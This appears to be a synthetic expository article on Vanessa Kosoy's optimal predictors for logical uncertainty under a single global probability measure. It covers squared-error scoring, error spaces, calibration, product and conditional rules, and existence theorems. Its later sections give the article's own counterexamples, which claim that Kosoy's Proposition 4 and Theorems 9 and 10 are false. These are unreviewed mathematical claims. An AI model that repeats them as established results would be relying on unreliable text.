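# Kosoy's optimal predictors for global probability measures

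## Probability for questions one lacks the time to answer

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about an answer that follows from what one already knows but that one has not computed or proved. For example, the digits of a large number determine whether it is prime, but a person who sees them may not know the answer. In 2015 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a series of posts on what probability could mean in these cases. The central object is the optimal predictor, an efficient algorithm that outputs estimates between 0 and 1 and whose average squared error no other efficient algorithm can beat by more than a vanishing amount. Kosoy wrote several versions of the theory, and in the version of 6 October 2015, every question comes from one fixed probability measure.

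Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, motivate the idea with a car's number plate. Two friends see the number 7614829. One claims it is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. The second friend cannot test whether it is prime mentally, but can do some quick checks. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the integers near N is prime, and 1/ln 7614829 is roughly 0.06. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, since half of all integers are even and almost no primes are. It is also not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4 respectively. The result is about 22% (nearer 24% if one keeps more digits of the logarithm). At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance of a prime exceeds one in eleven, so the second friend takes it, but loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

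The 22% was still a sensible number, but the usual accounts of probability don't explain it. A frequentist finds no frequency to measure, because 7614829 is either prime or not. A classical Bayesian treats probability as a degree of confidence, but assumes that doubt comes only from missing information. The second friend has all the information needed to settle the question and is uncertain only for lack of computing time.

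Several earlier authors had tried to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal logic. Kosoy and Appel doubt that this makes sense for every sentence. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime ends after a known, finite amount of work. A bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" may never end, since a search could find a counterexample but could not confirm that none exists, and a proof settles the bet only for someone who is certain that the axioms are consistent. Kosoy and Appel therefore start from a more abstract estimation problem, which consists of a function f from bit strings to numbers and a rule for drawing the strings at random. Each string x encodes a question, and f(x) is its answer, which is 1 for yes, 0 for no, or, in the general case, a number in between. The questions can still include sentences of logic, if someone supplies a rule for drawing them at random.

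### Why squared error picks out a probability

Suppose that an event has probability p and a forecaster reports the number q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. On average that comes to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. If 22% of the numbers that look like 7614829 under the same quick checks are prime, answering "composite" every time (q = 0) gives an average squared error of 0.22. Answering ½ gives 0.25, and answering 0.22 gives about 0.17. The average absolute error, by contrast, is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is linear in q, so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting 0 whenever p is below one half, and would report 0 here instead of 0.22.

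The same reasoning covers any quantity f and any forecaster with some information I. An estimate that uses only I is a function g(I), and its mean squared error splits into two parts:

E[(g(I) − f)²] = E[(g(I) − E[f | I])²] + E[(E[f | I] − f)²].

The cross term drops out because, for each value of I, the difference E[f | I] − f averages to zero. The second part is the uncertainty that remains once one knows I, and no choice of g reduces it. So the conditional expectation E[f | I] has the smallest mean squared error of all estimates that use only I. When f is a yes-or-no answer, E[f | I] is the conditional probability of a yes.

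Squared error is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. Kosoy and Appel use this property to argue that their definition deserves to be called probability. They add that squared error is the only rule with this property for expected values in general, which is too strong. For a quantity f between 0 and 1, the logarithmic penalty −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q) is also lowest on average at q = E[f]. This mistake does not affect their argument, which needs only that squared error has the property.

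### Limited time in place of limited information

Among the estimates that use only I, conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error. Kosoy uses the same measure of error but compares the estimates that an algorithm can produce in limited time by reading the whole of x.

"Limited" here means polynomial. An algorithm runs in time polynomial in a parameter n if it takes at most c·nᵈ steps, for some constants c and d. This definition describes how the running time grows with n, so it does not apply to a single number such as 7614829. Primality is a poor example in the strict theory, because a polynomial-time test has existed since 2002, and a predictor that runs the test has no error. The number plate illustrates the intuition, but a provable example has to come from cryptography.

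*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes a one-way function g as easy to compute and hard to invert. Given g(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces the same output, except with very small probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptography is impossible without them. Some have a hard-core predicate, a bit b(x) that no efficient algorithm can guess from g(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. If g also never sends two strings to the same output, then g(x) determines b(x), and someone with unlimited time would give the bit a probability of 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel use this kind of construction to show that the constant ½ can be an optimal estimate. No polynomial-time algorithm gets its mean squared error below ¼ by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ for every d.

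The analogy with conditional expectation is imperfect because there is always a best function of I, but there may be no best polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm that takes n² steps may be less accurate than one that takes n³, which may be less accurate than one that takes n⁴, and so on without end. Kosoy therefore requires only that no other polynomial-time algorithm do better by more than a small margin, and has to specify which margins count as small. Even with this weaker requirement, the existence of an optimal predictor has to be proved.

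Kosoy also allows the algorithms advice, a string that depends on the parameter n but not on the question, and that the algorithm can read without having to compute it. The advice need not be computable. For example, one bit of advice for each n could record whether the nth computer program ever halts. No algorithm can generate that sequence of bits, but an algorithm with the advice can simply copy the bit it reads. Complexity theorists call an algorithm with advice non-uniform. Polynomially long advice is equivalent to having a separate Boolean circuit of polynomial size for every n. Logarithmic advice is much shorter. A string of c·log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, few enough for an ordinary algorithm to try them all, if it has some way to recognise the good ones. In an optimality claim, the competing algorithms get advice as well as the predictor, so the predictor has to do about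 as well as algorithms that nobody could write down. For the same reason, a proof that such a predictor exists may not give anyone a program to run.

### What counts as a typical question

A mean squared error is a mean over questions, so the theory needs a rule for drawing them. Kosoy takes this rule from average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs instead of the worst ones. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, the field began in the 1970s because cryptographers needed problems that are hard on random instances, and others hoped to find algorithms that usually succeed on problems that probably no efficient algorithm can solve in every case. The field's basic object is a distributional problem, which pairs a yes-or-no problem about strings with a probability distribution over those strings.

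"Efficient on typical inputs" is surprisingly awkward to define. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that expected running time, which seems the natural measure, can go from polynomial to exponential when the machine model changes. Suppose an algorithm needs n² steps on every input of n bits except one, where it needs 2ⁿ. Under the uniform distribution, that input adds just 1 to the average. If the algorithm is simulated on a machine that squares all running times, which complexity theorists normally regard as a harmless change, the same input adds 2ⁿ. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem by requiring that the probability of taking more than T steps be at most p(n)/Tᶜ, for some polynomial p and constant c > 0.

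One can also cap the running time and tolerate some wrong answers, and Kosoy's theory starts from this option. A standard complexity class contains the distributional problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves with a negligible probability of error. Kosoy and Appel observe that one can equally require a negligible mean squared error. If rounding an estimate to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer, the estimate was off by at least ½, so the probability of error is at most four times the mean squared error. They then weaken the condition to allow a large mean squared error, provided that no other efficient algorithm has a noticeably smaller one.

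Complexity theorists have two standard ways to set up the distribution. One is a family of measures, with a separate probability measure μᵏ for each value of a size parameter k, such as the uniform measure on strings of k bits. Results then describe what happens as k grows. Levin's condition, as stated above for inputs of n bits, has this form. The other is a global measure, a single probability measure μ on all finite bit strings. Because there are infinitely many strings, a global measure cannot be uniform and must give long strings little weight. For instance, one can give the strings of length n a combined weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), for each n ≥ 1, and divide it equally among them. The weights add up to 1, and strings longer than 99 bits have a combined weight of 1%.

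A global measure suits someone who faces questions from one source and wants to know how much extra computing time would help. Under any such measure, finitely many strings have all but a tiny part of the probability, so the size of a typical question stays fixed while the algorithm's resources grow. A cryptographer who wants to know whether longer keys are safer needs a family of measures instead, one for each key length.

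### The family version and its error spaces

Kosoy began with families. In *Quasi-optimal predictors* the only parameter is k, and a predictor is a sequence of Boolean circuits Pₖ of size polynomial in k. For every rival sequence Qₖ of polynomial size, the predictor has to satisfy

E[(Pₖ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Qₖ(x) − f(x))²] + δ(k),

where x comes from μᵏ and f(x) is the true answer, 0 or 1. For an optimal predictor, the margin δ must be negligible. For a quasi-optimal one it only has to tend to zero, and Kosoy gives an example of a problem that has a quasi-optimal predictor and no optimal one.

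A commenter on *A complexity theoretic approach to logical uncertainty (Draft)*, an undated text that seems to precede the series, worried that optimal predictors might not exist for any interesting, nontrivial problem. The commenter asked for an example like computing the digits of π.

The worry loses much of its force in *Optimal predictor schemes*, where Kosoy adds a second parameter, j, for the resources available. The size of the question and the budget for answering it now vary separately. A circuit Pₖⱼ may have size polynomial in k and j, so may its rivals, and the inequality becomes

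E[(Pₖⱼ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Qₖⱼ(x) − f(x))²] + δ(k, j).

For a suitable choice of acceptable margins, every distributional decision problem has a predictor of this kind.

The set of acceptable margins is the error space. Kosoy requires four things of it:

- The sum of two functions in the space is in the space.
- Any function smaller than one in the space is in the space.
- If δ is in the space, so is δ raised to any power between 0 and 1.
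- The space contains 2⁻ʰ for some polynomial h.

These conditions let a proof use several approximations in succession. Adding two predictors also adds their errors, and rounding an estimate to h binary digits adds an error of about 2⁻ʰ. The condition on powers is needed because many arguments take a square root to get from a squared error to a plain error, which turns a margin of 0.0001 into one of 0.01.

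Negligible functions form an error space, and so do bounded functions that tend to zero. For schemes, Kosoy introduces a looser error space, Δ²avg, in which δ(k, j) has to approach zero only when averaged over an enormous range of budgets j, with weights that are even on the scale of log log j. A commenter asked how fast j must grow with k for δ(k, j) itself to go to zero. Kosoy replied that no rate is fast enough and that one has to take the average. Optimality in this sense is therefore a weaker guarantee than the word suggests, because a scheme can do badly at particular budgets, even infinitely many, as long as they are sparse on the log log scale.

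### From schemes to a single measure

Kosoy next replaced the circuits with randomised algorithms that run in time polynomial in k and j and read advice of logarithmic length, at most c₁ + c₂ log(k + 1) + c₃ log(j + 1) bits. The answers f(x) could now be any numbers from 0 to 1. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*, dated 30 August 2015, uses schemes and logarithmic advice together. It contains a result similar to the 22%. If the answers average α, and no efficient algorithm can single out a sizeable group of questions on which they average something else, then an optimal predictor scheme is approximately the constant α.

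In *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes* (30 September 2015), Kosoy replaced Δ²avg with a smaller error space that supports the same kind of existence theorems. A smaller space makes the optimality claim stronger because it limits how much competing predictors can outperform the optimal one. In the new space, the average over budgets must shrink at some minimum rate, rather than just tend to zero.

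Kosoy posted the work on global measures six days later; GreaterWrong (2015), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists it under 6 October. In this post, Kosoy replaces the family of measures with a single measure μ and drops k, but keeps j, the logarithmic advice and answers between 0 and 1.

Kosoy later reworked the theory into *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced on 31 December 2016 as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel last revised it in June 2019. The paper calls the posts' predictors "estimators", uses a "fall space" closely related to the error space, and replaces k and j with K₀ and K₁. It also returns to families of measures, so the October post remains the main source for the theory with a single measure.

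## One measure for all questions: the definition and its rules

In the version with a single measure, a problem is a pair (f, μ), where f gives a number from 0 to 1 for every string x that has positive weight under μ. The measure describes how often each question x comes up, and x alone determines the answer f(x). Kosoy puts no other restriction on f, so it may be uncomputable. For example, x could encode a computer program, with f(x) equal to 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever.

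A predictor consists of an algorithm P, a polynomial r and a sequence of advice strings a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on. At resource level j, the algorithm receives j, the question x, r(j) random bits and the advice a(j), and outputs a number Pⱼ(x) between 0 and 1. For some polynomial p and constants c₁ and c₂, it has to stay within two limits:

- P halts after at most p(j) steps.
- a(j) has at most c₁ + c₂ log(j + 1) bits.

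The first limit applies to x of any length, so when j is small, a predictor reads only the beginning of a long string. Since j is now the only parameter, increasing it raises the budget without changing the questions or their probabilities.

Fix an error space Δ, whose functions now depend on j alone. P is an optimal predictor for (f, μ) if for every predictor Q there is a function δ in Δ such that, for all j,

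E[(Pⱼ(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Qⱼ(x) − f(x))²] + δ(j).

The averages are over questions drawn from μ and over the random bits of each algorithm.

The definition allows a different δ for each rival Q, but a single δ covers all rivals with comparable resources. For each j, only finitely many programs have length at most c log j, and one of them has the smallest error within a given running time. A predictor can take that program's code as advice and run it. This predictor is also a rival, so its δ covers the weaker programs too. Several of the proofs below rely on this single δ.

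### Orthogonality and the rule for sums

Kosoy derives most of the rules from a property of the predictor's errors. Let S(x) be any bounded quantity that an algorithm can compute within the same limits on time, randomness and advice. If P is optimal, then the absolute value of

E[S(x)(Pⱼ(x) − f(x))]

is in Δ. For instance, let S(x) be 1 for strings that end in 1 and 0 for the others. The predictor's errors on strings that end in 1 must then nearly cancel out.

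The reason is that a rival could otherwise use S to correct P. Consider the rival P + tS, where t is a small number. Since P is optimal,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(P + tS − f)²] + δ.

Expanding the square and cancelling gives −2t·E[S(P − f)] ≤ t²·E[S²] + δ. If one chooses the sign of t to make the left side positive, and sets its size to √δ, the result is

|E[S(P − f)]| ≤ ½√δ·(1 + E[S²]).

Since Δ contains √δ whenever it contains δ, the right side is in Δ.

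The converse also holds. For any rival Q,

E[(P − f)²] = E[(Q − f)²] − E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(P − Q)(P − f)].

The second term on the right is never positive. The third has the form of the property above, with S = P − Q. If P has the property, this term is at most a function in Δ, so P is optimal. When P uses random bits, this S depends on the output of P as well as on x, so Kosoy and Appel let S take that output as an input.

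They also give a geometric picture. The point on a plane nearest to a given point f is the one where the line to f is perpendicular to the plane. The efficient predictors correspond to the plane, but only informally, because a randomised algorithm is not a single function.

The rule for sums (Theorem 2 in Kosoy's numbering) now takes one line. Suppose that f₁ + f₂ never exceeds 1, and that P₁ and P₂ are optimal for f₁ and f₂ under the same μ. For every S,

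E[S(P₁ + P₂ − f₁ − f₂)] = E[S(P₁ − f₁)] + E[S(P₂ − f₂)].

The absolute values of both terms on the right are in Δ, and Δ is closed under addition, so P₁ + P₂ is optimal for f₁ + f₂. Kosoy replaces any sum above 1 with 1, which brings it closer to the true value. For yes-or-no questions, the result for sums is the addition rule for mutually exclusive events. Theorem 3 gives the same rule for differences. Subtracting an optimal predictor for f₁ from one for f₁ + f₂, and replacing negative values with 0, gives an optimal predictor for f₂.

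Kosoy and Appel use orthogonality to define a second, stronger kind of optimal estimator, for which the sum rule holds without loss from square roots. Another post on the theory, *reflection with optimal predictors*, also introduces a stronger concept of optimal predictor and drops the condition on powers.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time. In Kosoy and Appel's example, a forecaster gives each of 60 people in a room a probability between 70% and 80% of being married. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 42 to 48 of them should be married.

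Theorem 1 applies to any choice of intervals [pⱼ, qⱼ], one for each j, such that the prediction Pⱼ(x) falls in [pⱼ, qⱼ] with probability at least ε, where ε > 0 is the same for all j. Let φⱼ be the average of f(x) − Pⱼ(x) over the x whose predictions fall in the interval. If P is optimal, then |φⱼ| is in Δ.

To see why, let w be the probability that a prediction falls in the interval. A rival can add a correction s to the predictions in the interval and leave the others alone, which lowers the mean squared error by w·s(2φ − s). The correction need not be exact. Any s between φ/2 and φ lowers the error by at least ¾wφ². Since no rival can gain more than δ, it follows that

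|φ| ≤ √(4δ/3w).

If a tenth of the predictions fall in the interval and δ is 0.0003, they are off by at most 0.063 on average.

The theorem has two further conditions that keep the rival's advice short. First, the function 1/(j + 1) must be in Δ, so that the rival can ignore any φ below this size and store a rough value of any larger one in few bits. Second, either the ends of the interval or the predictions must have a number of digits that grows at most like log j, so that the rival can test which predictions fall in the interval.

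### Products and conditional probabilities

If two events are independent, the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities. Theorem 4 gives a similar rule for two questions, x₁ drawn from μ₁ and x₂ drawn separately from μ₂. Under two conditions, P₁(x₁)P₂(x₂) is an optimal predictor for f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂).

The first condition is that μ₁ has a sampler, an efficient algorithm that draws strings with nearly the right probabilities. The differences between its probabilities and those of μ₁, added up over all strings, must be in Δ. The second is that (f₂, μ₂) has a generator, which draws a question together with a nearly correct answer. Its questions must meet the standard for a sampler, and the mean squared error of its answers must be in Δ.

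A generator can exist even when the questions are hard. In the earlier example of a one-way function g with a hard-core bit b, an algorithm can pick x at random, then output g(x) as the question and b(x) as the answer.

The proof shows where the two conditions come in. The error of the product is

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = (P₁ − f₁)f₂ + P₁(P₂ − f₂).

By orthogonality, it is enough to show that each part has a small average when multiplied by any efficient S(x₁, x₂). The first part would follow from the orthogonality of P₁ if S·f₂ were efficient to compute, but f₂ may be too hard to compute. The generator solves this problem by producing x₂ and its answer together. The second part needs only random values of x₁, which the sampler provides. Kosoy and Appel call their version of this theorem one of the central results of the paper.

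To define conditional probability, let D be a set of questions, and let μ|D be μ restricted to D and rescaled to total weight 1. The conditional estimate of f given D is an optimal predictor for (f, μ|D). Kosoy and Appel describe it as the best estimate of f(x) for someone who has been promised that x is in D. There may be no efficient algorithm for checking this promise.

In ordinary probability theory, one can define Pr(A | B) as Pr(A and B)/Pr(B), which makes the multiplication rule true by definition. Here the conditional estimate is defined separately, so the rule needs a proof. Let χ_D(x) be 1 if x is in D and 0 otherwise. Theorem 5 states that multiplying an optimal predictor for χ_D by a conditional estimate of f given D gives an optimal predictor for χ_D·f. For example, if the predictor gives x a 40% chance of being in D and the conditional estimate is 50%, the estimated probability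 that x is in D and has the answer yes is 20%.

By Theorem 6, dividing an optimal predictor for χ_D·f by one for χ_D gives an optimal predictor for (f, μ|D). The quotient is capped at 1 and rounded to h(j) binary places, where 2⁻ʰ is in Δ. If the denominator is 0, the estimate is set to 1. Because D has a fixed weight under a single measure, the only condition on D is that it contains at least one string of positive weight. In the family version, D has to keep at least some fixed share of the weight for every size k, since otherwise it could become so rare that even large errors inside it would fall within the margin.

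### Uniqueness and reductions

Two optimal predictors for the same problem give nearly the same estimates. By Theorem 7, if P is optimal, then another predictor Q is optimal exactly when E[(P − Q)²] is in Δ. One direction follows from the identity

E[(P − Q)²] = E[(P − Q)(P − f)] − E[(P − Q)(Q − f)],

since orthogonality makes both terms on the right small when P and Q are both optimal. The agreement is only on average over μ, and only as j grows. At any particular j, two optimal predictors can give quite different probabilities for the same string, so the theory does not fix a single correct value like the 22% for 7614829.

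Theorem 8 transfers an optimal predictor from one problem to another. Suppose that an efficient map ζ turns each question x of (f, μ) into a question ζ(x) of (g, ν). If P is optimal for (g, ν), one can estimate f(x) by applying P to ζ(x). The result is optimal for (f, μ) if 1/(j + 1) is in Δ and ζ is what Kosoy calls a pseudo-invertible reduction, which means that:

- The mean squared difference between g(ζ(x)) and f(x) is in Δ.
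- The probability that ζ(x) has no weight under ν is in Δ.
- An efficient algorithm with bounded output can estimate how many times more likely each string y is as a value of ζ(x) than as a draw from ν. Its mean squared error must be in Δ.
- Given ζ(x), an efficient algorithm can draw a random x′ with nearly the same probabilities as the questions that ζ sends to that string.

The second and third conditions prevent ζ from turning common questions into rare ones, on which P may do badly and still be optimal. The fourth is stronger than what average-case complexity theory normally requires of a reduction. Suppose that every x consists of a question y followed by its one-bit answer, and that ζ deletes the answer. Then f(x) is just the last bit of x, but predicting it from y alone may be hard. The fourth condition excludes this case if no efficient algorithm can restore the deleted bit.

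Together, these rules give a form of logical consistency. *Optimal predictor schemes* notes that the theory applies to the true sentences of a formal logic, and that with a suitable choice of measure the estimates approximately satisfy the usual coherence conditions. For example, if P is optimal for the truth of a sentence φ, then by the rule for differences 1 − P(φ) is optimal for the truth of "not φ". P("not φ") is also optimal for that question if μ does not make negated sentences too rare, because the map that puts "not" in front of a sentence is easy to undo. By uniqueness, P(φ) and P("not φ") then add up to nearly 1 on average.

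### Storing the answers in a table

All eight theorems assume that optimal predictors exist, and none proves that a given problem has one. Using a single measure also limits what the rules can describe. The following argument uses the definitions above and assumes that every function in Δ tends to zero. It does not appear in Kosoy's post.

For any ε > 0, some finite set of strings has total probability at least 1 − ε. A predictor can store the values of f on these strings in a table, to as many digits as necessary, and guess ½ on all other strings. The guesses add at most ε/4 to its mean squared error. Since the table is finite, it fits into the program. An optimal predictor must do as well as this predictor, up to a margin that tends to 0. This holds for every ε, so the optimal predictor's mean squared error tends to 0, even if f is uncomputable.

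As the advice grows, a single predictor can store larger tables of answers. Suppose the strings of each length n ≥ 1 have total probability 6/(π²n²), split equally among them. There are 1,022 strings of length 1 to 9, so a table of yes-or-no answers for them takes 1,022 bits. At j = 2¹⁰²⁴, log₂ j is 1,024, so the table fits into the advice. The longer strings have total probability 0.064, and guessing ½ on them adds about 0.016 to the expected squared error.

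Even a very large budget of j = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, allows only 40 bits of advice, which cover strings up to length 4. The remaining weight is about 0.135 and the error about 0.034. Covering each further length doubles the table, which requires squaring j, so the table's error falls only like 1/log log j.

The table's error falls slowly, but this can be fast enough to make the table optimal. If 1/log log j is in Δ, then so is the table's error, and no other predictor can reduce the error by more than that amount. The error space in Kosoy's existence theorems contains this function, so for this μ and any yes-or-no f, a predictor is optimal in that space exactly when its mean squared error is in the space. This need not hold for measures that put more weight on long strings. If the weight of length n is proportional to 1/(n log² n) for n ≥ 2, the table's error falls only like 1/log log log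 j, which is too slow for that error space.

The argument also affects calibration. Take a yes-or-no question and a fixed interval from a to b, with 0 < a < b < 1. Every prediction in the interval is off by at least c, the smaller of a and 1 − b, so the probability that a prediction falls in the interval is at most the mean squared error divided by c². If the mean squared error is 0.016, for instance, at most a tenth of the predictions can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. As the error tends to 0, so does this probability, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply because it requires the probability to be at least ε at every j. The theorem still applies to intervals that include 0 or 1, and to intervals that move towards 0 or 1 as j grows.

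The bound √(4δ/3w) holds without a fixed ε. It implies that predictions of about 60% come true about 60% of the time as long as δ shrinks faster than w, the share of such predictions. Calibration at intermediate probabilities therefore depends on how fast the margins in Δ shrink compared with the predictor's remaining uncertainty.

With a family of measures, uncertainty can persist because the questions can get larger along with the budget. There are 2ᵏ strings of k bits, and advice of length proportional to log k can hold the answers to only a tiny fraction of them. When the questions come from a hard-core bit, the constant ½ remains an optimal estimate at every size, so predictions near ½ never become rare. If a single measure mixes the same questions, with short keys more common than long ones, the predictor still answers about ½ for keys too long to break, but the share of questions with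 such keys goes to zero as j grows.

Kosoy and Appel say they use families in the later paper because they ask only for asymptotic optimality, and the family's parameters define the limit. This reason does not by itself rule out a single measure, which also has a limit, as j goes to infinity.

The choice also matters for counterfactual questions, which are about what would follow if something false were true. These have no meaning in ordinary logic because a contradiction implies everything. Kosoy and Appel show that conditional estimates given D can be essentially unique even for strings outside D, as long as the estimated probability of being in D does not get too small, and they interpret these estimates as answers to counterfactual questions. Under a single measure, an optimal predictor for membership in D gives nearly all strings outside D a probability that tends to 0, so that probability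 can have no fixed positive lower bound.

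## Whether an optimal predictor exists

The eight rules hold in any error space, but the choice of space decides whether an optimal predictor exists. If Δ contains every bounded function that tends to 0, existence is trivial, because a lookup table of stored answers is already optimal. For a single measure, Kosoy chose a smaller space, the bounded functions δ for which some exponent a > 0 satisfies

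(log log j)ᵃ · δ(j) → 0 as j → ∞.

Logarithms here are to base 2. The function log log j grows very slowly, reaching 4 at j = 65,536 and only 10 at j = 2¹⁰²⁴. The space contains 1/log log j and its square root, but not 1/log log log j.

### Searching for the best program

According to Theorem 9 of the October post, every problem (f, μ) has an optimal predictor in this space. Its advice at level j is the program of at most log j bits that has the smallest mean squared error when run for j steps. The predictor runs this program on the question x for j steps and reads the output as a binary fraction. There may be no way to compute which program is best.

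For problems that have a generator, Theorem 10 replaces this advice with a search. At level j, the algorithm tests each of the first j programs on j² random questions from the generator, allowing j steps per question, and averages the squared differences between the program's outputs and the generator's answers. It then picks the program with the lowest average and runs it on x. The search takes about j⁴ steps, plus the time for the generator. The only advice it needs is the generator's, if the generator uses any.

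With j² samples, the average for a single program has a standard deviation of at most 1/j. By Chebyshev's inequality, all j averages are within j^(−1/4) of their expected values with probability at least 1 − j^(−1/2). For example, at j = 10,000, they are all within 0.1 with probability at least 99%.

Kosoy and Appel compare their version of this algorithm to Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in parallel and checks their outputs until one solves the problem. Levin's method needs solutions that are easy to check. An estimate such as 22% can't be checked on the question at hand, so Kosoy's algorithm checks programs on other questions whose answers are known. This is empirical risk minimisation, the statistical method of choosing the hypothesis with the smallest average error on a sample. Here the hypotheses are programs. As in agnostic learning, the guarantee is that the chosen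 program does nearly as well as the best one in the class, though even the best may be bad.

### Why polynomially more time should gain little

Both theorems compare a predictor with rivals that may use more time and advice than it does. Let E(j) be the mean squared error of the predictor in Theorem 9, and let M(j) be the largest value of E at level j or above, so that M never increases. For any rival Q there is a power m such that, at every level from jᵐ upwards, the predictor's search includes the program that Q runs at level j, with its advice written into it. Therefore M(jᵐ) is at most Q's error at level j, and

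E(j) ≤ (error of Q at level j) + G(j), where G(j) = M(j) − M(jᵐ).

The predictor is optimal if G, the gain from raising the budget to the power m, is in Δ for every m.

Raising j to the power m adds a constant to log log j, since log log jᵐ = log log j + log m. If one plots M against u = log log j, then G is the difference between the curve and a copy of it shifted by log m. The area under this difference, from u = 0 to any U, is

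∫₀ᵁ (M(u) − M(u + log m)) du = ∫₀^(log m) M(u) du − ∫_U^(U + log m) M(u) du ≤ log m,

because M is at most 1. For squaring, the total gain over all budgets is at most 1. In terms of j, the sum of G(j)/(j log j) is finite.

A finite total does not bound G at each individual j. Kosoy tried to get such a bound from Proposition 3, which covers functions that never increase. If g never increases and has finite area under its graph, the area between U/2 and U is at least (U/2)·g(U). This area tends to 0 as U grows, so U·g(U) also tends to 0. This would put G in Δ.

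### The gap

The proof of Proposition 4 applies Proposition 3 to a difference like G. M never increases, but G can, because it is large just before a sudden drop in M and small elsewhere. The following counterexamples are not from Kosoy's posts or the later paper.

According to Proposition 4, if ε(j) is between 0 and 1 and never increases, then for any polynomial q, the difference between ε(j) and a suitable weighted average of its values from q(j) onwards is in Δ. Take q(j) = j², and let ε start at 1 and drop by 1/(2k²) at j = 2^(2^(2ᵏ)), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The drops add up to π²/12, or about 0.82, so ε stays between 0 and 1.

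| k | Level of the drop | log log j | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 2²⁵⁶ | 8 | 1/18 |
| 4 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 16 | 1/32 |

If j is one step before a drop, j² is past the drop. Every value in the average is therefore lower than ε(j) by at least 1/(2k²), and so is the average itself, for any choice of weights. At these levels log log j is about 2ᵏ, and 2ᵃᵏ/(2k²) goes to infinity as k grows, for every a > 0. The difference is therefore not in Δ, so Proposition 4 is false.

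Theorem 9 itself is also false. Let μ divide a total weight of 6/(π²k²) equally among the strings of length 2ᵏ, for each k ≥ 1, and give all other strings no weight. Block k, the set of strings of length 2ᵏ, has N = 2^(2ᵏ) members. Fix the answer to each string, 0 or 1, by a separate fair coin toss.

Let P be any predictor with at most c log j bits of advice at level j. At the level where log j is N/(32c), rounded down, P has at most N/32 bits of advice.

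- For any fixed advice, P's expected squared error on a coin-toss answer is at least ¼. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities strays from its mean, the probability that P's average error on the block is below ⅛ is at most e^(−N/32).
- There are fewer than 2 · 2^(N/32) possible advice strings. The probability that any of them brings the error below ⅛ is at most 2 · (2/e)^(N/32). The sum of these bounds over all k is finite, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many exceptions. Since there are only countably many programs and constants c, a single choice of answers works against every predictor.
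- A rival can copy P outside block k and look up the answers to block k in a table of N bits. Its advice is about 33c log j bits, which is allowed. It beats P by at least ⅛ of the block's weight, or about 0.076/k².
- At this level log log j is about 2ᵏ − log(32c), so the rival's advantage is not in Δ, just as in the first counterexample.

More advice for P does not help, because the argument works for every c. This problem has no optimal predictor in the October error space.

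This happens only if the measure gives long strings a lot of weight. In the example, the total weight of strings longer than n falls only about as fast as 1/log n. If that weight falls at least as fast as some positive power of 1/n, the lookup table is already optimal, so Theorem 9 is true but adds little.

### What happens to Theorem 10

The coin-toss example does not refute Theorem 10, because the problem has no generator of the required accuracy. A generator's advice is also limited to a constant times log j bits, so it can't contain most of the answers to block k at the levels where P fails. The generator would have to leave out these questions or answer many of them wrongly, and either error is too large for Δ. Theorem 10 is still unproved, however, because its proof relies on Proposition 4.

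It is false under a strong cryptographic assumption. Suppose that a one-way function g permutes the strings of each length n and has a hard-core bit b. Suppose also that, for some constant c > 0 and all large n, no algorithm with 2^(cn) steps and cn bits of advice can guess b(x) from g(x) with a probability above ⅝. Then any algorithm within these limits that estimates b(x) from g(x) has a mean squared error of at least ⅛. Let the questions be g(x) for random keys x of length n = 2^(2ᵏ), again with weight 6/(π²k²) for each k, and let the answers be b(x).

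This problem has a generator that, at level j, draws keys of length up to j and outputs g(x) and b(x). It omits only the longer keys, whose total weight is roughly 0.6/log log j, so its error is in Δ. Take any predictor P and a level j = 2^(γn), where γ is small enough that P's time and advice stay below the cryptographic limits. P's error on keys of length n is at least ⅛. A rival predictor can answer these questions perfectly by trying all 2ⁿ keys. This takes about j^(1/γ) steps, which is polynomial in j, so the rival is allowed. Its advantage is again about 0.076/k² when log log j is about 2ᵏ.

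Refuting Theorem 10 without some assumption of this kind would require proving that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can take a question x, find random coin tosses that would make the generator produce x, and return the answer that comes with them. Its error is in Δ. The search in Theorem 10 eventually includes this algorithm, and a polynomial delay adds only a constant to log log j, so the search's error is also in Δ.

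### Two error spaces that work

The later paper uses an error space that matches what the argument about areas proves. Kosoy and Appel index their problems by n parameters, of which the last measures resources and the other n − 1 describe the questions. With n = 1, no parameters are left for the questions, so there is a single measure. Their space, called F_uni, then consists of the bounded functions δ for which

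Σ δ(j)/(j log j), summed over j ≥ 2, is finite.

Their Theorem 5.1 shows that the predictor from Theorem 9, with the best short program as advice, is optimal in this space for every problem. For n = 1 this follows from the inequality above, since the sum of G(j)/(j log j) is finite. The drops in the counterexamples don't prevent optimality, because each one affects only a short stretch of the log log scale and the sum of 1/k² is finite.

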